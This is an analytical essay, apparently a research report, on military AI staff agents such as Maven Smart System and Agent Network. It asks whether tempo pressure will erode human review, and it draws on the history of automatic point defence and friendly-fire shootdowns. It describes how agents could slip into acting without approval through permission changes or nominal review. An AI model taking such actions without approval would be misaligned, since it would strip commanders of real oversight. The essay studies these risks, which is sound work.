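# Will time pressure push language-model staff agents into acting on their own?

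## What is a staff agent, and where does advice end and action begin?

Military headquarters now use language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, to sort intelligence reports, draft plans and lay out options for strikes. Officials who describe these systems say a human officer makes the decision. By contrast, armed forces long ago let many point-defence weapons fire automatically, because a crew with a few seconds' warning could not decide fast enough. These are short-range weapons that protect one ship, base or vehicle against incoming missiles, shells or drones.

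Headquarters work looks less urgent than that, and a planner can usually take another ten minutes. But the plans and target lists that leave a headquarters feed strike processes that have become very fast, and the staff who produce them feel pressure to keep up. Tempo pressure is the incentive to shorten or drop human steps in order to keep up with the enemy, the volume of work or a faster system downstream. Whether it will lead headquarters software to act on its own, as incoming missiles did with naval guns, depends a good deal on what "acting" means for software that produces only text, lists and messages.

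### What a staff does

A staff is the body of officers and specialists who gather the information a commander needs and turn the commander's decisions into orders. Most armed forces divide the work in similar ways. The intelligence section estimates where the enemy is and what the enemy will do next, and helps decide where to point the sensors. The operations section runs the current fight, and the plans section prepares for the fight next week or next season. Logistics keeps track of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and of the ships and aircraft that carry them. A fires cell matches targets to weapons such as artillery, aircraft or missiles. Legal advisers check proposed strikes against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when troops may use force.

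These sections write mostly for each other, and much of what they write is used in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, an intelligence analyst spots a missile launcher under a line of trees in a satellite image and nominates it as a target. Colleagues check that it really is a launcher, not a lorry carrying pipes, and that nothing nearby is on the list of hospitals, schools and other places the force must not strike. The fires cell proposes a weapon and estimates the danger to civilians. Logistics staff know whether that weapon is at the right airfield. A lawyer reads the package, and an officer with the authority to do so approves it. Operations sends the order, and after the strike intelligence judges the damage from new images.

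Only one step in that chain is an explosion. The others are documents, list entries and messages, and someone else works from each one. If the analyst was wrong about the pipes, everyone later in the chain builds on that mistake, however careful their own work is.

Formally, the staff advises and the commander decides, but commanders regularly delegate authority. The officer on the night shift can move a drone without waking the general, provided the general has said beforehand what the night shift may do and reads about it in the morning. A headquarters therefore already has a routine for letting subordinates act first and report later, and software could start acting under it without a new theory of machine autonomy.

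### Models, agents and permissions

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training builds on that skill so that the model can do tasks such as answering questions, summarising and writing code. On its own, the model only produces text. Engineers make it an agent by running it in a loop with another program, which gives it a goal and a list of software tools, such as a database search, a map and a message system. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next request. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the job is done.

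Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* defines agentic AI as AI that performs tasks on behalf of a user, such as running a scheduled search or an email campaign. A staff agent is a language-model system of this kind that uses software tools to do multi-step headquarters work, such as sorting reports or drafting orders.

The word "autonomous" is too broad to separate advice from action. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes agentic AI as models that can complete specific tasks autonomously. In that sense every agent is autonomous, even one that tidies a calendar, because nobody approves each search it runs. In a war, the moment that matters is when the output takes effect. Decision support is software output that changes nothing until a person acts on it. Autonomous execution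 means that an agent's output takes effect (a sensor moves, an order goes out, a target enters a strike list) without a person approving that item.

The same model can advise or act, depending on where the surrounding program sends its requests, so we can infer little about how much a system can do unasked from how clever it is. Suppose an agent has a tool called "task drone". If the tool writes to a folder of drafts, the agent is giving decision support. If it writes to the drone squadron's work queue, the agent is executing. An administrator could move a system from one to the other by changing its permissions, without a new model or new hardware, and an outsider looking at the screen might not notice.

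### Five steps of delegation

There are several arrangements between a system that only reports and one that acts alone. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the officer in charge does nothing.

| Step | What the agent does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informs | Reports what it has found | Nothing happens |
| 2. Recommends | Proposes a particular action | Nothing happens |
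| 3. Acts after approval | Prepares the action and carries it out once a person approves that item | The action waits |
| 4. Acts unless stopped | Announces the action and carries it out after a set delay | The action goes ahead |
| 5. Acts and reports | Carries out the action, then tells a person | The action has already happened |

Imagine that at 02:14 a listening aircraft picks up a radar signal from a valley where the staff knew of no radar. The signal could come from a new air-defence battery, which would endanger every aircraft on the morning's schedule, or from a decoy or an old radar switched on for maintenance. The nearest surveillance drone is forty kilometres away, watching a road for a convoy.

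At step 1, the agent matches the signal against a library of known radars and writes a short note reporting a probable mobile air-defence radar, its grid reference and the time it was first heard, 02:14. The duty officer reads the note, looks up which drones are flying, weighs the road against the valley and makes the calls.

At step 2 the note comes with a proposal to send the drone from the road to the valley. The drone will need about fifteen minutes to get there, and the road will go unwatched for an hour. The officer still has to move the drone, and while doing so may well remember that the convoy matters more tonight than the agent could tell from its data.

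At step 3 the agent has also written the tasking message, plotted the route and filled in the airspace request, and the officer can send all of it with one button. The officer now judges the agent's plan instead of arranging the flight, which is quicker and also a different mental task.

At step 4 the screen shows the same package with a ninety-second countdown, and the message goes out unless the officer cancels it in time. At step 5 the drone is already turning when the officer reads that it has left the road. The officer can send it back, but nobody can recover the footage it missed.

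Autonomous execution begins at step 4. The drone flies the same route at steps 3 and 4, and an attentive officer can prevent the flight at either step. But if the officer is on the telephone and doesn't respond, the drone stays where it is at step 3 and leaves at step 4. Military writers often describe roughly the same arrangements as a human "in the loop" (step 3), "on the loop" (step 4) and "out of the loop" (step 5).

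Small staff actions have consequences mainly through what other people do with them later. Moving a camera hurts nobody by itself, and a sensible commander might delegate it on a busy night. But someone may then use the drone's video to confirm the radar as a target, and the hour when the drone wasn't watching the road may be why nobody saw that the convoy was carrying refugees.

Step 3 also depends on the quality of the approval. A review step is a point in a workflow where a named person must examine an item before it moves on. If that person lacks the time or information to disagree, the review becomes nominal approval, and the work proceeds much as it would at step 4. A diagram of the software would not show the difference, because the approval button is present in both cases.

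Even at step 1, an agent that reads four hundred reports and shows an officer twelve has decided, without anyone's approval, that the other 388 can wait. This is still decision support by the definitions above, since no sensor moved and no order went out. But the officer can overrule only a recommendation, not the omission of a report they never saw. Because the scale is based on who authorises an effect, it is a poor measure of influence, and a system at the bottom can still shape most of what a headquarters believes.

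In a real product, each step applies to a task rather than to the whole agent. The same agent might update a map without asking (step 5), draft a supply request for signature (step 3) and only comment on targets (step 1).

### Maven Smart System: from detection to strike order

The Pentagon's main AI-enabled command software is Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir. The US military uses it for intelligence, planning and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 to have AI look through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an unusually detailed public account of how the software works, based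 partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

Published counts of Maven's users differ somewhat. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure of over 50,000 in May. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior official said in September that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Nobody disputes that use is growing, and the war with Iran that began in February explains much of the growth.

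Maven takes users from detection to strike in roughly the following steps. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents into a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images and are a different technology from language models, put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Human analysts are still responsible for checking these labels. When a user selects a detected target, the software shows which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, ranked by an algorithm. The user can compare how long each would need, how far away it is and how much fuel it has. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

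In a March 2026 presentation that CSIS quotes, Stanley said the work was now done "all from one system." It had previously needed eight or nine, and people carried detections from one to the next by hand. These handovers were slow, and analysts hated them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that staffs spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it. But each handover also put the detection in front of somebody who might notice that it was wrong, although nobody had designed the process for that purpose.

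CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment. Its most striking evidence is an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than two thousand. The passage CSIS quotes gives no error rate for either group, so it supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about judgment.

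On the five-step scale, the yellow box is step 1 and the ranked list of weapons is step 2. The strike order is step 3, because the software transmits it only after a user has chosen the target and the weapon. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a person advances the process at each of these steps. CSIS does not say whether that person is the officer with legal authority to approve the strike or an operator acting for one, in which case the officer's approval could be nominal.

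Language models came to Maven later, through a layer of Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS lists three tools in it. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and run analyses on them, which is step 1. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information and software tools. A March 2026 Palantir post describes agents that take in detections from drone sensors and suggest what to do next, so these assistants reach step 2. Maven Logic is harder to place because it lets people build, test and release functions that run on language models, without writing code. A function could summarise a file or, in principle, send output to another system, so its step depends on what its maker connected it to.

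In a 2023 Palantir demonstration video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield in ordinary English, gets back information and proposed courses of action, and then uses the same window to set parts of the plan in motion. Palantir was still planning these capabilities, but the video shows that the company wanted the conversation to lead to action.

One Maven feature may already go past step 3, in administrative work where few people would think to look for machine autonomy. Before American intelligence can go to an ally, someone has to decide that the ally may see it, and that process is notoriously slow. Maven's Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature tracks the policy, processes requests and includes a library of rules that runs on a language model. Palantir's documents also describe it as "auto-disseminating releasable products to partner networks". That description could mean that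 a person rules each product releasable and the software only delivers it, which is step 3, or that the software applies a standing rule and then delivers the product, which is step 5.

The model behind Maven's language tools has been changing. It was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon used through Maven in the Iran war. In early 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out over Anthropic's limits on the use of its model, including a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move off Claude within six months. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work to other models by October. A new model may make a tool better or worse at its job, but it doesn't change the tool's step, which is set by its permissions.

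Units also build their own tools on top of Maven. When the Iran war began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data specialists on the floor of its operations centre, where they built about 33 small applications in two weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes two of them. One reads incoming State Department cables and summarises those likely to affect the command, for instance where a country might refuse overflight. The other answers the commander's morning question about what happened in the last 24 hours. It takes about 15 seconds to produce a summary of movements and delays that used to take a small team hours. Both tools do only step 1. The cable reader also illustrates the problem of omissions, because it filters cables by whether they are likely to matter.

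Maven is spreading beyond the sections that first used it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that officials are adding force readiness, supply chains and budgets to a system that began as a bridge between intelligence and operations. Stanley's stated aim is a "golden thread" of data that runs from the sensor to the decision and the action that follows.

CSIS counts NATO allies among Maven's users, and where they work in the same interface, the same steps apply. Stanley's testimony describes a second shared system, the Sky Blue Environment, a digital workspace in which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and military aid for Ukraine. By that description, people use it to share information, and no agent in it acts on anything.

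### Agent Network: options "within seconds"

Unlike Maven, which began with images and added language models later, Agent Network has been about AI agents from the start. It originated in a six-page strategy memo that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, addressed to the Pentagon's leadership on 9 January 2026 (the Trump administration had by then renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War). The memo set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a tight timetable (Department of War, 2026). The second, Agent Network, was to develop and try out AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers nearly everything a staff does.

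In the memo, Hegseth told his subordinates that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He also ordered monthly reporting on how quickly each project deployed its tools and how short it made the operational cycle. Project managers under those instructions have figures to improve, and every human step in the workflow makes those figures worse. Defense One noted at the time that the strategy did not mention ethical use, though it also did not explicitly withdraw the department's older preference for human control.

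The Department of War announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June 2026 in a press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department said agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they found into clearly presented options for commanders "within seconds". It added that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. Perez, writing for the trade outlet MeriTalk, reported that the project would start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that officials wanted one common network of agents instead of tools that each unit builds for itself.

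As described, this is a step 2 system. The agents find something, turn it into options and stop. The promise of seconds applies to the machine's share of the work and doesn't specify how long the commander will have to choose.

The denial is narrower than it first sounds. It rules out steps 4 and 5 for selecting targets and for striking them, but it does not mention moving a sensor, sending a request to another headquarters or changing the shared map that everyone else works from. An agent that redirected the drone in the radar example without asking would contradict the sentence about commanders and "every decision" only if the Pentagon counts moving a drone as a commander's decision, and with human staffs it often is not one. The meaning of "select" is also unclear when software scans thousands of reports and presents a handful of options, because the agents have already narrowed the choice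 before the commander makes it.

Palantir supplies the command-and-control foundation for the project, and a small firm called Lumbra supplies the software that coordinates the agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, describes three of the platform's components. One traces each claim an agent makes back to the original data, so that a specialist can check it before anyone decides. Another links findings across datasets and tags them by sensitivity. A third enforces rules on the agents, tests them before deployment and monitors them afterwards. The tracing credibly addresses half of the problem of nominal approval by giving reviewers the information they would need to disagree, but the headquarters determines whether they also get the time.

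Agent Network's status since June is unclear. Hegseth's memo required a first demonstration by users within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (18 August 2026) that the Pentagon had missed the deadline for its pace-setting projects and had made no statement about their status. The claim that it had made no statement is too strong, because the press release had come out nearly eight weeks earlier and Stanley had described several of the projects to Congress in May.

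But a press release is weak evidence of a working system. In this one the department named contractors and partner commands but reported no exercise or users, and the testing and delivery of "combat-credible" tools were still planned. In September the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the project, still had the January wording on its website and reported no progress there. In November Wheatley mentioned it only as a project for which the Pentagon had named Lumbra. As of late 2026, it is fairest to say that the Pentagon has launched the programme but has not publicly shown it working. There may well have been a classified demonstration that Kane and Chaudhry had no way of knowing about.

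### Thousands of small agents, and some meant to act

Most of the Pentagon's agents are outside its two flagship systems. GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for commercial AI models, had 1.2 million users by May 2026, and Stanley told Congress that people had deployed over 60,000 agents through its Agent Factory. Some search the US Code for legal requirements. Others give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, in place of what Stanley called static manuals. Both kinds provide information, which is step 1, but a soldier who asks an agent whether something is lawful and can't reach a lawyer may treat the answer as more than information.

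No public document places the other tens of thousands of agents on any scale, and probably no one in the Pentagon could. A defence intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. European Command is developing what Stanley's testimony calls an Agentic Warfighting initiative, for better decision-making and "process automation". "Process automation" could describe anything from step 3 upwards.

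The clearest plans for steps 4 and 5 come from people who defend computer networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up of agents in roles such as network analyst. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan, Project Griffin, for agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and automatically take defensive action against intruders. Project Griffin is still an aim, and one Army official expressed concern that poorly secured agents would give attackers a new target.

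Network defence is a borderline case of staff work. An intrusion can spread faster than a duty officer can read the alert, so the Army wants automatic action here for much the same reason that navies wanted it for their guns.

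## How did point defence come to fire automatically?

Navies began to let guns fire automatically after small boats proved able to sink large warships. In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles, and later anti-ship missiles flew so low that a crew might see one only a minute or so before it hit. In response, the US Navy brought Phalanx into service in 1980, a fast-firing gun with a radar on the same mount. The radar searches for and tracks incoming objects, and a computer works out whether each one is heading for the ship. If one is, the gun fires and corrects its aim by tracking both its bullets and the target.

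Phalanx does nearly the same work in its manual and automatic modes. In manual mode it recommends firing and waits for an operator to press the button, which is step 3 on the five-step scale. In automatic mode it fires as soon as a track meets its criteria. An operator can order it to hold fire, so this is nominally step 4. But the gun is effective only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which a missile at 300 metres per second crosses in five seconds. In practice, the crew makes the decision to fire when it turns on automatic mode, perhaps hours earlier, and learns the result afterwards.

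Aegis, the combat system that the Navy first put to sea in 1983, applies the same idea to interceptor missiles with a much longer range. Its designers worried that Soviet bombers, ships and submarines would fire more missiles at once than any crew could handle. Aegis crews therefore write rules beforehand that describe a threatening track by features such as its speed, height and course. A crew can handle each engagement itself, let the system prepare everything and leave the firing to an operator, or let it fire at any track that fits the rules unless someone stops it. People still make the judgement when they write the rules, but they make it before seeing the target, much like a general who tells the night shift in advance what it may do.

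### How much time is left for a person?

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth for most of its flight. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect it is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's and the missile's heights in metres. For an antenna 15 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it, that is 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 25 seconds.

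The crew doesn't get all of that time. The radar has to form a steady track, and someone or something has to classify it. The interceptor has to fly out and meet the missile far enough away that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship. If R is the distance at which the radar first sees the missile, r the shortest acceptable distance for the interception, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed and d the time that detection and classification take, the time left for a person is

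(R − r)/v − r/u − d.

The table uses an interception at 4 kilometres, an interceptor averaging 800 metres per second, and five seconds each for detection and classification. These round numbers are illustrative, since real values differ between systems and are mostly secret.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
| Lost because the interception must happen 4 km out | 13 s | 4 s |
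| Interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Detection | 5 s | 5 s |
| Classification | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left for a person | 55 s | 6 s |

A person can press a button within six seconds, but hardly has time to decide whether to. If the crew also wants time for a second shot, and needs five seconds to see whether the first missed, the first interceptor must reach the faster missile 14 kilometres out. That is impossible even if the ship fires the instant the missile comes over the horizon. A second shot is possible against the slower missile, but allowing for it cuts the time a person has to decide from 55 seconds to about 41.

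If four of the slower missiles arrive together, one officer has only about 14 seconds for each, even with a single shot at each. These times support automatic fire against fast missiles and against salvos. The case is weaker for one slow missile, because 55 seconds is long enough for a decision, though not always for a well-informed one.

### Patriot's borrowed automatic mode

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, protects a much larger area than a ship's gun does, and friendly aircraft fly through that area all day. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the system's automation by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

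In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. These are steps 3 and 4 again. Hawley complains that automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American system against ballistic missiles. Safeguard was meant to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where it was reasonable to let a computer take over after a single approval. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it was much easier to mistake one object for another. Its designers included the automatic mode because it was available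 from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found that automatic mode handled unusual or ambiguous situations too poorly to be used against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too complicated and too quick for a person to do by hand, so crews switched to automatic mode. How many Scuds they hit is still disputed. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and by Hawley's account the Army came home very pleased with its performance. It kept using automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned where this would lead, but the warning had no effect.

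Time pressure explains only part of this history. The automatic mode existed before the Army had much use for it. The Army later did need it, but the mode then stayed on in situations where the need was weaker.

### What trust cost in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine, destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and that none caused damage. It called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the three people in them.

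Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those thirty days, and Patriot wrongly shot down roughly one in every 20,000. Those two friendly aircraft still made up nearly a fifth of Patriot's eleven engagements; the other nine were against missiles. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. The Board made a similar point, noting that with 60 batteries watching that many flights, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions.

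The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second kind of challenge. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had poor information about nearby aircraft. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered the many types available worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

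The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, but they had little reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

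After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The officer had forgotten, or didn't know, that batteries in automatic mode would fire once their launchers were ready. The interceptor launched, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

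A human step added for safety triggered the firing, because the person who took it was wrong about what the machine would do next. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board also looked beyond individual mistakes. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, but Hawley was less sure that this could work. People are bad at supervising a machine that is almost always right, and a general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments on automation bias, the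 tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, study the same problem. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the second shootdown by forbidding batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. So armed forces can reverse automation. But the warning time for a ballistic missile is often too short for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley thinks the ban effectively took Patriot out of the war. The ban did no harm only because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to shoot at.

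### The same error without an automatic mode

Leaving the decision to people, as the Army could have done with Patriot, does not always prevent mistakes. People made the decision on 3 July 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but it was an airliner climbing on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai.

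According to the chronology in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds of that time, and had less than a minute for the final decision. Meanwhile, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range with one of its guns jammed.

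The Aegis data were accurate. The ship's tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily past 12,000 feet. But a petty officer kept reporting, and by the end was shouting, that it was losing height and gaining speed. The officer responsible for air defence passed this on to Rogers as fact, though a glance at the console display would have disproved it. Navy medical specialists suggested that some of the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they already believed. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an operator had picked up a signal typical of an Iranian F-14, possibly from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

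The crew made some attempts to identify the aircraft. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the airliner's late departure. One officer stood up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning and went on fighting the gunboats.

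Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, believed that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. This suggests that an automatic system might have done better. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the mistaken reports of descent were decisive, and pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Aegis could detect that Flight 655 was climbing but not that it was an airliner, and the flight was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. An automatic mode might therefore have fired too, depending on the rules a crew had written.

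The design may be partly to blame. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that flaws in software development contribute to military accidents. The Department of Defense investigation lends this some support, because the large screens Rogers used to follow the battle could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. Crowe recommended adding a simple indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

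The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was watching the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to the frigate and gave off no fighter radar signal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the *Sides* was in less danger than the *Vincennes*, but it suggests that the load on the *Vincennes*'s crew mattered as well as the time pressure.

Rogers also had a recent example of the opposite mistake. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the same waters and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had a Phalanx, but the crew hadn't put it in automatic mode. Afterwards the Navy revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them.

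Crews still make this kind of error. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed another. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an incoming missile, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, roughly meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also cites a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

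### How urgency became a ground for lighter review

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012, more than thirty years after Phalanx entered service. The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, generally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding.

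Several groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they are defending an installation, vessel, aircraft or vehicle with people in it. These weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, such as testing and legal review, but the exemption makes urgency, together with the defence of people, a reason for less scrutiny by senior officials.

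The exemption depends on both an attack that leaves very little time and an operator who can step in, but the less time there is, the less the operator can do. Under the Department of Defense directive, a system counts as operator-supervised if it is designed so that the operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, whether or not a person with six seconds would know that something was wrong. Hawley found that an older requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defence, because developers and users considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console.

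The next exemption from senior review covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, which may have nobody aboard. Unlike the exemption that covers crewed ships, it is not limited to defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for any autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need".

### Six conditions that made automation acceptable

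Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot gained acceptance on broadly the same grounds. Some of these were true from the start, and others were assumptions.

1. The window is shorter than human reaction. This was true from the start for very fast missiles, for salvos and for the last few seconds in which a gun can work. It was not true of everything the automatic modes came to cover. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

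2. The task is narrow. This was true of Phalanx, which has to work out only whether an object is about to hit the ship. It was less true of Patriot, which had to sort everything that flew through a large area.

3. Targets are objects and easy to classify. The intended targets were indeed objects, since a missile has no crew. Easy classification was reasonable to expect of Safeguard at the edge of space, but for Patriot it was an assumption carried over with the software. When it failed, the "object" had two people in it.

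4. The purpose is defensive. This was true of all three systems throughout, but it did not protect the Tornado, which the battery shot down in self-defence.

5. Performance can be tested. Engineers can fire at target drones and count the hits, so this was true of interception from the start. It was much less true of telling friend from enemy in a crowded war. Hawley reports that in tests of later Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script.

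6. Waiting is plainly worse than erring. For a ship with a missile coming over the horizon this was true, and the *Stark* showed what waiting could cost. Patriot crews learned to act as if it were always true, but on the night of 22 March 2003 waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

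## How can pressure build when no single staff decision is urgent?

Most staff work has no deadline like the one an incoming missile sets for a ship's crew, but an officer reviewing a supply plan or a target package can still come under pressure in three ways. The work around the review may speed up, more items may arrive than the reviewers can handle, or the staff may come to believe that the enemy has stopped checking. The calculations below, except those with a cited source, use round numbers for illustration.

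### When the review becomes the slow part

Suppose a staff spends ten hours analysing a target, and an officer then spends 30 minutes reviewing the result. The review takes about 5 percent of the total time. A commander in a hurry would probably leave the review alone, because halving it would save only 15 minutes out of ten and a half hours.

If agents cut the analysis to ten minutes, the job takes 40 minutes and the review is 75 percent of it. Halving the review would then shorten the whole job by more than a third. The officer reviews at the same speed as before but is now the main cause of delay.

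Pressure builds in this way whenever software speeds up everything except the check. Drew Cukor estimated that collecting data once took 97 percent of staff time. If software cut that to the equivalent of 3 percent, the analysis would become half of the job, even though it took no longer than before.

The air tasking cycle, in which a headquarters plans a day of air missions, is a real process that could change in this way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe its standard timetable in *Beyond Targeting*. It allows 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Choosing targets takes about 24 hours, matching them to weapons and aircraft takes another 30 (the two overlap), and writing the orders takes six. Scheduling aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours, which they expect software to reduce to a few. Writing the orders would take a button press plus the time "needed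 to review and approve the products", so review would take up almost all of that last stage.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want this to happen. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and one of the two saw how much it frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But they warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may underestimate how much time and how many people it takes to make a judgement.

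A staff could also use the time it saves for better review. In the example above, it could double the review to an hour and still finish more than nine hours earlier than before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly suggest that staff planning ammunition could use the saved time to react faster or to examine plans for longer.

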